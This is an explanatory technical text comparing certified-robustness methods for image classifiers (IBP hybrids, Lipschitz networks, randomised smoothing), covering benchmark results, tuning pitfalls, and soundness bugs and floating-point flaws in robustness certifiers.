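Published scores used to be hard to compare because research groups used different training schedules, verifiers and amounts of tuning. For CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues trained every method on the same seven-layer convolutional network, with the same verifier and a systematic search over settings. The table shows some of their results. EDAC is a refinement of adversarial training, and ≈0 means the verifier proved none of the first ten test images robust within 1,000 seconds each.

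| Dataset and ε | Training method | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial training | 88.67% | 72.41% | ≈0 |
| | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| | SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% |
| | TAPS | 74.44% | 62.62% | 61.27% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training | 78.71% | 35.93% | ≈0 |
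| | EDAC | 78.95% | 42.48% | ≈0 |
| | IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| | SABR | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% |
| | TAPS | 49.96% | 35.69% | 35.25% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial training | 46.78% | 33.16% | ≈0 |
| | IBP | 26.77% | 19.84% | 19.82% |
| | SABR | 30.58% | 21.16% | 20.96% |
| | TAPS | 28.64% | 21.71% | 21.58% |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 28.49% | 27.73% |

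At ε = 2/255 the hybrids clearly improve on IBP. MTL-IBP beats it by 8 points in certified accuracy and 11 in clean accuracy. At 8/255 the gain in certified accuracy almost disappears. Every method in the benchmark certifies between 35.1% and 35.5%, except CROWN-IBP at 32.59%. The hybrids mostly improve clean accuracy at this radius.

The largest drawback of certified training is also the loss of clean accuracy. The same network with ordinary training classifies 91.27% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Adversarial training at 8/255 reduces this by about 13 points, and MTL-IBP reduces it by 37, so a network with some of the best certified robustness at that radius mislabels 46 of every 100 unaltered images. On Tiny ImageNet, ordinary training reaches 47.96%, and MTL-IBP reduces this by 12 points. The loss nearly disappears only on an easy task such as MNIST at ε = 0.1, where MTL-IBP classifies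 99.18% of clean images correctly, against 99.50% for ordinary training, and the verifier certifies 98.37%.

Mao and colleagues also counted how many units a clean image activates. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radius, no certified training method kept as many units active as adversarial training did, which suggests that much of the network goes unused.

Changing the method may do little at large radii because some images seem hard to certify with any method. Mao and colleagues took six MNIST networks, each trained with a different certified training method, and counted how many of the six certified each of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. If the networks failed independently, all six would certify about 6,816 images, and at least one would certify practically every image. Instead, all six certified 9,180 images, and none certified the same 452.

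### Robustness that is hard to prove

The adversarially trained networks in the table have little or no certified accuracy. At ε = 8/255, however, one of them, EDAC, withstands a strong set of attacks on 42.48% of test images, about six points more than any of the certifiably trained networks. Its accuracy on clean images is also 25 points higher than the best of theirs.

Judging which network is more robust depends on how far one trusts the attack. The IBP network's true robust accuracy lies between 35.28% and 35.48%, while the EDAC network's lies between roughly zero and 42.48%. Plain adversarial training largely survived the attacks that broke other defences, so it would be surprising if a better attack took EDAC from 42% to below 35%. EDAC is probably the more robust network, although nobody can prove it.

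Branch-and-bound fails on such networks because too many of their units are unstable. Mao and colleagues estimated the number by sampling points in each ball and counting the units that switched on or off between them. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, IBP training left about a third as many unstable units as EDAC did. A verifier may have to split on each unstable unit, so a moderate difference in their number can determine whether it finishes in a second or not at all.

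The ≈0 entries are weak evidence because each rests on only ten images. De Palma ran a verifier on the first 500 test images for another set of adversarially trained networks, allowing up to 600 seconds per image. It certified 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, none on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 17.4% on Tiny ImageNet. If a network's true rate were 17.4%, a random sample of ten images would contain no certified images about 15% of the time, so the true rate behind a ≈0 entry for Tiny ImageNet could easily be well above zero. Even so, 17.4% was only about half of what De Palma's certifiably trained network achieved on the same 500 images.

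Choosing networks by certified accuracy therefore selects partly for robustness and partly for ease of proof. If an undetected adversarial example would do serious harm, a guaranteed robust accuracy of 35% may be preferable to an apparent 42%. For most ordinary uses, giving up 25 points of clean accuracy for that guarantee would be hard to justify.

The two aims don't always conflict. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, TAPS had slightly higher adversarial accuracy than standard adversarial training (94.66% against 93.83%), although EDAC reached 95.02%. De Palma and colleagues found that, with shallower networks and longer training, pure IBP training could beat a strong form of adversarial training in accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 when the radius was large.

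### Comparing whole trade-offs

Raising a setting such as τ usually increases a method's certified accuracy and reduces its clean accuracy, so one method can produce a range of results. Most earlier papers published a single point from this range. CTBENCH tuned for certified accuracy, which sometimes reduced clean accuracy more than necessary. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should instead compare Pareto fronts. A configuration is on a method's Pareto front if no other configuration of that method improves one of the two accuracies without reducing the other.

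They searched for these fronts automatically, training 300 configurations of each method on each benchmark. To limit computation, they used IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN to guide the search, and ran a complete verifier only on the promising configurations. Verifying the MTL-IBP front on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 still took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds gave the same front in 208 hours. The researchers suggest that the field should aim for networks that can be verified quickly, rather than keep raising time limits to gain a few more certificates.

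Much of the apparent progress since IBP reflected poor tuning of the older methods. CTBENCH reported 67.60% clean and 57.11% certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP, a 2019 method, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but Kaulen and colleagues found a configuration that reached 76.33% and 60.94%. SABR and MTL-IBP remained ahead at that radius, with one SABR configuration reaching 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy. The newer methods also improved substantially on Tiny ImageNet, where MTL-IBP went from 35.97% clean and 27.73% certified accuracy in CTBENCH to 39.75% and 30.67%.

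At 8/255, all four methods that Kaulen and colleagues compared contributed points to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP were best when clean accuracy had priority, and SABR and MTL-IBP were best when certified accuracy did, but the differences were modest. One IBP configuration reached 50.98% clean and 35.35% certified accuracy, while one MTL-IBP configuration reached 54.18% and 35.27%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled, with only marginal improvement since researchers began to train with IBP. They also warn against reading much into small gaps, because repeating a training run with a different random seed changed the results by up to half a point, more than many of the differences between published methods.

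### Scores tuned on the test set

The scores probably overstate how well these methods do on new images, because researchers in this field commonly use the test set both to choose settings, such as τ or the learning rate, and to report results. Kaulen and colleagues call this practice clearly problematic, but they followed it in their main experiments to keep their figures comparable with earlier ones.

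They also measured its effect. In a second search on CIFAR-10, they chose the settings using a fifth of the training images, set aside as a validation set, and looked at the test set only at the end. The fronts from this search were worse than the original ones for every method at ε = 2/255, and almost always worse at 8/255. The researchers conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance.

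None of this affects any individual certificate, which covers one network and one picture regardless of how the learning rate was chosen. If 6,441 of 10,000 test pictures have certificates, the network's predictions on those 6,441 are robust within the ball.

That count is not a reliable estimate for other pictures. Suppose that each of 300 networks would certify 64% of all the pictures it might ever be given. On a random test set of 10,000, their scores would vary by chance, with a typical error of about half a point. If the errors were independent, the best of the 300 would score about 65.4%, and a developer who chose that network and reported its score would overstate its true rate by about 1.4 points. Real networks tend to succeed and fail on the same pictures, so the true inflation is smaller, but the example shows that it could be as large as the improvements that papers report. The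 margin of error given earlier for a test set of this size assumes that nobody used the test set to choose the network.

This is an ordinary statistical mistake, and choosing settings on separate data avoids it. It matters here because developers can inflate the average by selecting settings on it, which reintroduces a little of the problem certification was supposed to remove.

### Learning from a network that resists attack

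Two methods from 2026 are designed to recover some of the lost clean accuracy through distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. Both use an adversarially trained teacher, which is accurate and resists attacks but is nearly impossible to certify. The student has the same architecture but also trains on an IBP term, so that a verifier can certify it.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains the student to imitate the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. It adds this distillation to CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP that averages the attacked and certified margins before computing the loss. Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, distillation raised mean clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and mean certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 41.31% to 43.86% and certified accuracy from 26.45% to 27.61%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255,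 clean accuracy rose by one point, while certified accuracy went from 34.89% to 35.05%, a change well within the variation between runs. De Palma tuned directly on the evaluation sets, but the baseline came from the same code and similar tuning, so the comparison between the two is more trustworthy than the absolute figures.

The other method, AD-CERT, comes from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. It trains a student network on attacked images to match the probabilities that a teacher network assigns to the clean ones. This matching loss replaces the adversarial loss in MTL-IBP, so even the adversarial part of the objective no longer measures error on the true label. AD-CERT reached 65.08% certified and 79.21% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.84% and 53.69% at 8/255, and 28.19% and 40.06% on Tiny ImageNet. The students' clean accuracy was 9.5, 19.9 and 6.7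 points lower than their teachers', respectively.

It is hard to say whether CC-Dist or AD-CERT is better. In its own paper, CC-Dist certifies 64.60% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 in the run chosen for comparison with other methods. In the AD-CERT paper's re-run, which used a different setup and teacher, it certified 59.80%, although clean accuracy was within about half a point of the original. This gap of nearly five points is larger than any gain that either paper reports over the best earlier certified score. Distillation is also not clearly better than careful tuning. The MTL-IBP configuration that Kaulen and colleagues found for Tiny ImageNet certifies 30.67% of images, 2.5 points more than AD-CERT, at nearly the same clean accuracy and without a teacher.

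Distillation has moved the plateau at 8/255 by at most about half a point. The one clear exception that both distillation papers list is SortNet, which certifies 40.39% of CIFAR-10 test images at that radius with 54.84% clean accuracy. Instead of ReLU layers, it uses layers that can never increase the distance between two inputs, so the architecture itself limits how fast the output can change. At the smaller radius, SortNet certifies 56.94%, about eight points less than the best ReLU networks.

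## What do Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing certify?

Like SortNet, Lipschitz networks limit how fast the output can change, but they do it by constraining their weights. Randomised smoothing gets a similar limit by adding noise to the input many times and taking a majority vote of the predictions. Most work on both uses ℓ2 distance, so the scores below aren't comparable with the ℓ∞ scores above. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 contains pictures at an ℓ2 distance of 0.43, while the usual ℓ2 radius for Lipschitz networks is 36/255, or 0.14.

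### From a margin to a radius

A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose a network's list of class scores, treated as a vector, has a constant of L under ℓ2 distance. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance r, the score vector moves by at most Lr. That movement does the most damage when half of the effect lowers the correct score and half raises a rival's. Each score then changes by Lr/√2, so the margin falls by √2·Lr. The label therefore can't change within this distance:

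radius = m(x) / (√2·L)

The toy network from earlier has hidden units ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its weight matrix stretches every vector by a factor of √2, and a ReLU never increases distances, so L = √2. On the input (0.6, 0.4) the margin is 0.8, which gives a radius of 0.8/2 = 0.4. The radius is exact here, because lowering x₂ by 0.4 brings the margin to zero.

For a deeper network, multiplying the constants of the layers always gives a valid upper bound, but it can be far too large. The constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. If one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂ and the next does the reverse, together they leave the input unchanged, yet the product is 4 and the certified radius is four times too small. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) computed a bound of more than ten million for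 a CIFAR-10 network trained in the ordinary way, which makes its certificates useless.

### Layers that never stretch, and losses that widen margins

Most designers therefore give every layer a constant of at most 1, which keeps the whole network's constant at or below 1. They prefer orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, because multiplying the constants of such layers gives the exact constant of their composition. Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where they impose the constraint. Some add a penalty to the loss when a weight matrix W strays from orthogonality (WᵀW = I), but this usually makes W only approximately orthogonal. Others compute W from unconstrained parameters θ with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as exp(θ − θᵀ). A third approach changes the optimiser so that W stays orthogonal at every training step.

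The activation function matters too. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it sets negative values to zero, which shortens many vectors. Leino and colleagues got better results with MinMax, which sorts the values in pairs and keeps them all.

Training has to produce wide margins as well as a small Lipschitz constant L, since a network that gives every class the same score has a constant of zero and certifies nothing. Ordinary training can widen margins by scaling up the weights, but this raises L by the same factor. With L fixed at 1, certifying a radius ε requires a margin above √2·ε, which is 0.2 for ε = 36/255 and 1.41 for ε = 1. A common way to train for such margins is to subtract √2·L·ε from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy loss. Each margin m_j then becomes m_j − √2·L·ε, which is its proved lower bound within ε of the input. The resulting loss is therefore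 an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, unlike the losses of the IBP hybrids.

### GloRo's extra class

Leino and colleagues turned certification into ordinary classification. Their networks, called GloRo Nets, have one additional output that stands for "abstain". In the form that Brau and colleagues give, its score is:

s(x, abstain) = (highest score of any class other than the predicted one) + √2·L·ε

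If the predicted class still has the highest score, its margin is larger than any attacker could remove, so the prediction is certified. Otherwise, the network abstains. On the input (0.6, 0.4), the toy network's scores are 1.0 and 0.2. At ε = 0.2, "abstain" scores 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, which is below 1.0, so the prediction is certified. At ε = 0.5, "abstain" scores 1.2 and the network abstains, which is correct because the boundary is only 0.4 away.

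The developer trains with standard cross-entropy on the enlarged list of classes, in which "abstain" is never the right answer. The abstain score rises with L, so gradient descent lowers L while raising the correct class's score. As with the certified loss for IBP, a loss below ln 2 on an example means the example is certified.

On CIFAR-10, this training brought the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant down to 15.8. Leino and colleagues also found a lower limit of 11.0 on the true constant, so the bound is at most about 1.4 times the true constant. As with IBP, training on a loose bound made it much tighter. They also proved that if a network's local constants, measured separately around each point, certify some finite set of points, then another network can certify the same points with a single constant for the whole input space. The theorem doesn't show that training will find that network.

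Their CIFAR-10 network had 77.0% clean accuracy and 58.4% certified accuracy at ε = 36/255. Certifying the whole test set took 0.4 seconds. However, bugs in the published code undermined the guarantees.

### Billion-parameter networks

For a long time, Lipschitz networks did poorly on ImageNet, a large set of photographs usually sorted into 1,000 classes. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, blame this partly on the computation needed to keep large matrices orthogonal. Their optimiser takes small steps along the set of orthogonal matrices, using a short approximation to the matrix exponential, and removes the accumulated error once per pass through the data. They also replaced convolutions, the layers that usually combine neighbouring pixels. They proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if all it does is shift the image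 and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and does the mixing with orthogonal matrices.

They trained separate networks for the two radii:

| Network | Clean, ε = 36/255 | Certified, ε = 36/255 | Clean, ε = 1 | Certified, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 1 billion parameters | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

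At ε = 1, the earlier LiResNet reached only 18.8% clean and 14.2% certified accuracy. The gain at 36/255 is less impressive. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, certified 40.7% using generated training images. A network more than twenty times its size, trained without generated images, certified only half a point more. Doubling LipNeXt's size added about one point at either radius.

These radii are small for ImageNet pictures, which at the usual resolution have 224 × 224 pixels and 150,528 values. An attacker who spreads an ℓ2 distance of 1 evenly over those values changes each by less than one of the 256 brightness levels. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) estimates that the same distance would also allow a change of 25 levels at each of 100 pixels.

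### Why standard attention has no Lipschitz constant

LipNeXt uses design ideas from transformers, the architecture behind most language models, but leaves out their central operation, self-attention. Self-attention replaces each item in a sequence with a weighted average of all the items. The weights come from dot products between items, so the input determines both the values being averaged and their weights.

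Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. A simplified case shows why. Let each item be one number, and let the weight that item i puts on item j be proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ). If xᵢ = 0, all the weights are equal and the output is the plain average. A small increase in xᵢ shifts weight towards the larger items, which changes the output more when the items are further apart. At xᵢ = 0, the output's rate of change with respect to xᵢ is the variance of the items plus 1/N, for N items. For the sequence 0, c, −c, the rate is 1 when c = 1, 67 when c = 10 and 6,667 when c = 100.

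If the inputs have a limited range, a Lipschitz constant does exist. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats this restriction as unimportant in practice, since the set of possible inputs is finite. But certification needs a small constant. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known bounds grow with sequence length and input size. The bounds of successive layers also multiply.

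Kim and colleagues proposed replacing the dot product in attention with a negative squared distance and tying some of the weights. This gives attention a finite Lipschitz constant for sequences of a fixed length, but their ℓ2 bound still grows slightly faster than the square root of that length. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. A developer therefore can't compute useful certificates from an existing language model's margins.

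### A majority vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it doesn't analyse the network at all. It takes any base classifier, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, and records the label. The smoothed classifier's answer is the label that the base classifier gives most often under such noise. Let p_A be the probability of that label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same within an ℓ2 distance of:

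R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65 = 1.16.

The proof works for any base classifier because it finds the worst one. Suppose there are only two classes, and the attacker moves the input by a distance r. Among all classifiers that choose A with probability p_A before the move, the one that loses the most has a flat boundary at right angles to it. Only the noise along that one direction then matters, and the probability of A falls to:

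Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

In the example, a move of 0.5 can lower the probability from 99% to 91% at worst, and lowering it to 50% takes a move of at least 1.16. A real network is unlikely to have this worst-case boundary, but every network does at least as well as one that has it. Cohen and colleagues also showed that no larger radius can be certified from p_A and p_B alone.

Brau and colleagues point out that randomised smoothing also gives a Lipschitz certificate. After Φ⁻¹ is applied to the smoothed probabilities, each transformed value has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the base model. The certificate covers only the majority vote over noisy inputs. The base classifier may be as fragile as before, so a developer who deploys it without the noise gets no guarantee.

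### Sampling limits the radius

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the certifier estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then another 100,000 to find a lower limit on p_A at 99.9% confidence. They took p_B to be at most 1 − p_A. Each certification attempt therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate.

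Even a unanimous vote cannot establish that p_A is 1. If all n copies agree and α is the permitted chance of error, the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius therefore cannot exceed about 1.9 for any image, even if the base classifier gives the same answer for every input. Ten times as many votes would raise the maximum radius only to about 4.3σ.

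Raising σ is the other way to get a larger radius, but the added noise hides more of the image. On ImageNet, the best setting for a radius of 0.5 was σ = 0.25, with 67% clean and 49% certified accuracy. For a radius of 3, it was σ = 1, with 44% clean and 12% certified accuracy.

### Training the base classifier, and the cost of using it

The theorem holds however the developer trained the base classifier, but an ordinary network is not trained on such noisy pictures and often misclassifies them. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on pictures with Gaussian noise of the same σ, using a standard loss. This loss contains no bound, but reducing it usually increases the certified radius, because better accuracy under noise raises p_A, on which the radius depends. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020)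 describes work that went further. One group added adversarial training, and another trained the network to maximise the certified radius itself. Such training has to estimate the radius from samples, so the proof still comes from a separate vote afterwards. More recent systems use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove noise before classification.

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture using 100,000 noisy copies, and 0.15 seconds to make a prediction without a certificate using 100 copies. Certifying with fewer copies is now common, but *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) still describes 2,000 forward passes per picture as typical.

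One proposal is to replace most of the vote with a quick test, calibrated on a sample of unlabelled pictures. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the full vote certified 70.06% of pictures, whether or not their labels were correct, and the quick test approved 56.11%. The test needs one pass instead of 1,950, plus 50 to choose the label. But it guarantees only that, on average over future pictures, an attacker can change the label and still get approval at most 5% of the time. This is much weaker than a certificate because it does not apply to any particular picture or class.

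### Why smoothing struggles with ℓ∞

An ℓ2 certificate of radius R also gives an ℓ∞ certificate of radius R/√d in d dimensions, because every point in that ℓ∞ ball lies within an ℓ2 distance of R. For ImageNet √d is 388, so certifying the common ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 this way requires an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. Even if all 100,000 noisy samples were classified the same way, randomised smoothing would need noise with a standard deviation σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white.

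Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other distances. Three papers from 2020 show that no choice of noise removes the dependence on dimension:

- Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise drawn independently for each input value. For a fixed noise level and fixed vote shares, the largest ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, as it does with Gaussian noise.
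- Blum and colleagues allowed any noise distribution that guarantees a given ℓ∞ radius for every base classifier. They proved that the variance must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the pixels, so dividing a Gaussian ℓ2 radius by √d is almost optimal.
- Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, let the noise distribution vary with the input. They found that a method using only the label probabilities can't certify useful accuracy beyond an ℓ∞ radius on the order of 1/√d.

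All of these results apply to certificates that treat the base model as a black box. A method that used more information about the network might do better but would lose the main advantage of smoothing.

Cohen and colleagues note that high-resolution images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so sharper pictures aren't necessarily harder to certify. Averaging 7 × 7 blocks of an ImageNet picture reduces noise with a standard deviation of 3.2 to about 0.46, which is roughly what a 32 × 32 picture would need for the same ℓ∞ radius. If only coarse features matter, the extra noise a sharper picture needs is offset by the extra noise it can tolerate.

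### Comparison with IBP

| | IBP and its hybrids | Lipschitz networks | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The network's label is constant in a ball, usually ℓ∞ | The network's label is constant in a ball, usually ℓ2 | The majority vote is constant in a ball, usually ℓ2 |
| Certainty | Complete, if the mathematics and code are right | Complete, if the mathematics and code are right | Usually 99.9% per certificate |
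| Cost per picture | About two forward passes with IBP, up to many minutes with a complete verifier | One forward pass | About 2,000 to 100,000 forward passes |
| Scale reached | Tiny ImageNet, in the benchmarks above | ImageNet, with 2 billion parameters | ImageNet, with any classifier that tolerates noise |

Smoothing still certifies more pictures on ImageNet. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used a standard 50-layer network to reach 37% certified accuracy at a radius of 1, with 57% clean accuracy. The larger LipNeXt reaches 22.4% and 41.0%. Cohen and colleagues tested only 500 pictures, but the gap of almost fifteen points in certified accuracy is much larger than the sampling error of about four. At a radius of 0.14, smoothing reaches 56.08% in tests by Zargarbashi and colleagues, and LipNeXt reaches 41.2%. Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high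 for security-critical uses. For most other uses, the number of forward passes smoothing needs is probably the bigger obstacle, especially if the base model is large.

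## Can the certified score rise when robustness has not?

The certified score can rise when robustness has not, and this has happened. A certificate can be false even when the theorem behind it is correct, because the program that calculates it may have a bug, or because the deployed network rounds its numbers while the theorem applies to exact arithmetic.

A Lipschitz network's certified radius, m(x)/(√2·L), is valid only if L is at least as large as the true Lipschitz constant. If a program computes L as a tenth of the true constant, the certified radii are ten times too large, and certified accuracy rises although the network has not changed.

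### A fragile network that scored 98.42%

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found an error of this kind in the published code for GloRo Nets, the Lipschitz networks with an extra "abstain" class. They trained an ordinary MNIST network, without trying to make it robust, and it labelled 98.45% of the test images correctly. They then repeatedly halved every weight in the second-to-last layer and doubled every weight in the last layer. The two changes cancel because 2 × ReLU(z/2) = ReLU(z), so the network's behaviour and its true Lipschitz constant stayed essentially the same.

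The GloRo certifier now reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified. So at most about 13% of the test images were both correctly classified and robust.

The error was in the calculation of each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. The GloRo code estimates this norm by power iteration, which starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by MᵀM, where M is the layer's weight matrix. This turns the vector towards the direction that M stretches most. After each multiplication, the code divides the vector by its length to bring the length back to 1. The programmers added 10⁻⁹ to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.

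That addition is harmless unless the weights are very small. If a layer has a single weight of 10⁻⁵, one multiplication by MᵀM leaves a vector of length 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing by 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ gives a length of 0.09 instead of 1. The vector keeps shrinking at later steps, and the computed norm comes out too low. The error was only 6% in this example, but it gets much worse with smaller weights. If a layer's norm starts at 1, halving its weights about fifteen times brings the vector's length after one multiplication below 10⁻⁹.

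Tobler and colleagues found two other ways the code could issue false certificates. When classes tied for the highest score, the code ignored all of them while looking for the runner-up. It therefore certified any input whose scores were all equal, at every radius, even though the margin was zero. With weights near 10⁻³⁸, rounding made the computed Lipschitz constant zero, so the code certified everything.

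Even with these bugs fixed, power iteration approaches the true norm from below. For a layer that stretches one direction by 3 and leaves the other unchanged, starting halfway between the two directions gives successive estimates of 2.24, 2.98 and 2.9998. Each estimate is too small, so the radius computed from it is too large. If the random starting vector lies exactly along the unstretched direction, the estimate stays at 1.

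### A certifier with its own proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what each routine must guarantee, and Dafny checks a proof that the code meets that guarantee. The main guarantee is that whenever their routine returns "certified", no input within ε of the original gets a different label.

They replaced power iteration with Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces M with MᵀM, which squares the norm each time. It then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never less than the spectral norm, and takes more square roots to undo the squarings. For the same two-direction layer, the estimates are 3.16, 3.01 and 3.0001. Stopping early makes the certified radius too small, which is safe. The program also calculates with exact fractions, so its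 own arithmetic introduces no unnoticed rounding.

On untampered networks trained with GloRo, the new certifier gave almost the same scores as the old code. Certified accuracy was 95.40% on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 and 35.95% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141, which are 0.01 and 0.22 percentage points lower than the old code's scores. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, and each image then took about 8 milliseconds. Tobler and colleagues consider the old code good enough for training, as long as a verified certifier issues the certificates afterwards.

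The new certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that layers usually add. This partly explains why the CIFAR-10 network had only 57.7% clean accuracy. The proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra, and it still describes a network that computes with exact real numbers.

Other certification tools have had errors too, not just GloRo. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 small networks with 206 planted adversarial examples that strong attacks could not find, then ran well-known verifiers on them. Any certificate covering a planted example had to be false. On one network, the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each certified all nine cases that contained a planted example. Both relied on a library whose code assumed that an average-pooling window, which replaces a patch of values with their mean, always moves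 by its own width. The developers have since fixed this. In a 2023 competition, another verifier, Marabou, reported proofs for every problem in one set. The organisers later found the result unsound because of the way Marabou used an external solver.

### The network that actually runs

Computers usually store network values as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. In the common 32-bit format, the order of an addition can change its result:

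(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0  
(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

The format keeps 24 binary digits and 16,777,217 needs 25, so rounding drops the 1 in the first line. A network layer adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and the order of addition depends on the hardware and the software library. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that the resulting differences are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that verifiers produce.

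*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that some adversarial examples submitted by the verifiers violated the specification on one machine but not on another. The organisers scored the main track twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The number of results they counted as incorrect, or as lacking a valid counterexample, rose from 62 to 495, though one tool accounted for 437 of these.

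*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves in general that a correct proof about the ideal network may not hold for the deployed one.

Lipschitz certificates might be safer than most, because their loose bounds could absorb rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on the Dafny certifier he had helped to write. For the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) networks, he found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the standard radii, he searched around every certified test image and found none.

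He then let an adversary set the weights, adding a constant of a million or more to the values in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect at the output. The two cancel almost perfectly in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the constant is so large that the small true signal falls in the digits that rounding discards. The altered MNIST network kept 98.33% clean accuracy, but Murray found adversarial examples for 24 of its 9,549 certified images at the standard radius. He also found them for 204 certified images in Fashion MNIST and 370 in CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the certified CIFAR-10 images. These counts are minimums because the search could have missed some.

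A larger Lipschitz constant can't solve this. Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the network as executed has no Lipschitz constant at all. Murray's certifier instead keeps the constant from exact arithmetic and subtracts a separate allowance for rounding:

computed margin − K·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

K is the most the exact margin can change per unit of distance, and it is at most √2·L. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the original input, and E₂ bounds it at the worst input in the ball. In the toy network from earlier sections, the margin is 0.8 and K is 2, so at ε = 0.3 this leaves 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2 to cover rounding errors. The certifier would accept the input if E₁ and E₂ were each 0.05, which totals 0.1, and refuse if each were 0.15, which totals 0.3.

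Murray proved that if this condition holds for every rival class, and the weights pass a check that no number grows too large for the format, then the network as executed gives the same label to every representable input in the ball. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the theory. The certifier rejected all 598 false certificates on the altered networks and certified nothing on those networks at the standard radii.

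The allowance for rounding reduces certified accuracy on untampered networks too:

| Dataset and radius | Exact-arithmetic certificate | Floating-point certificate | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

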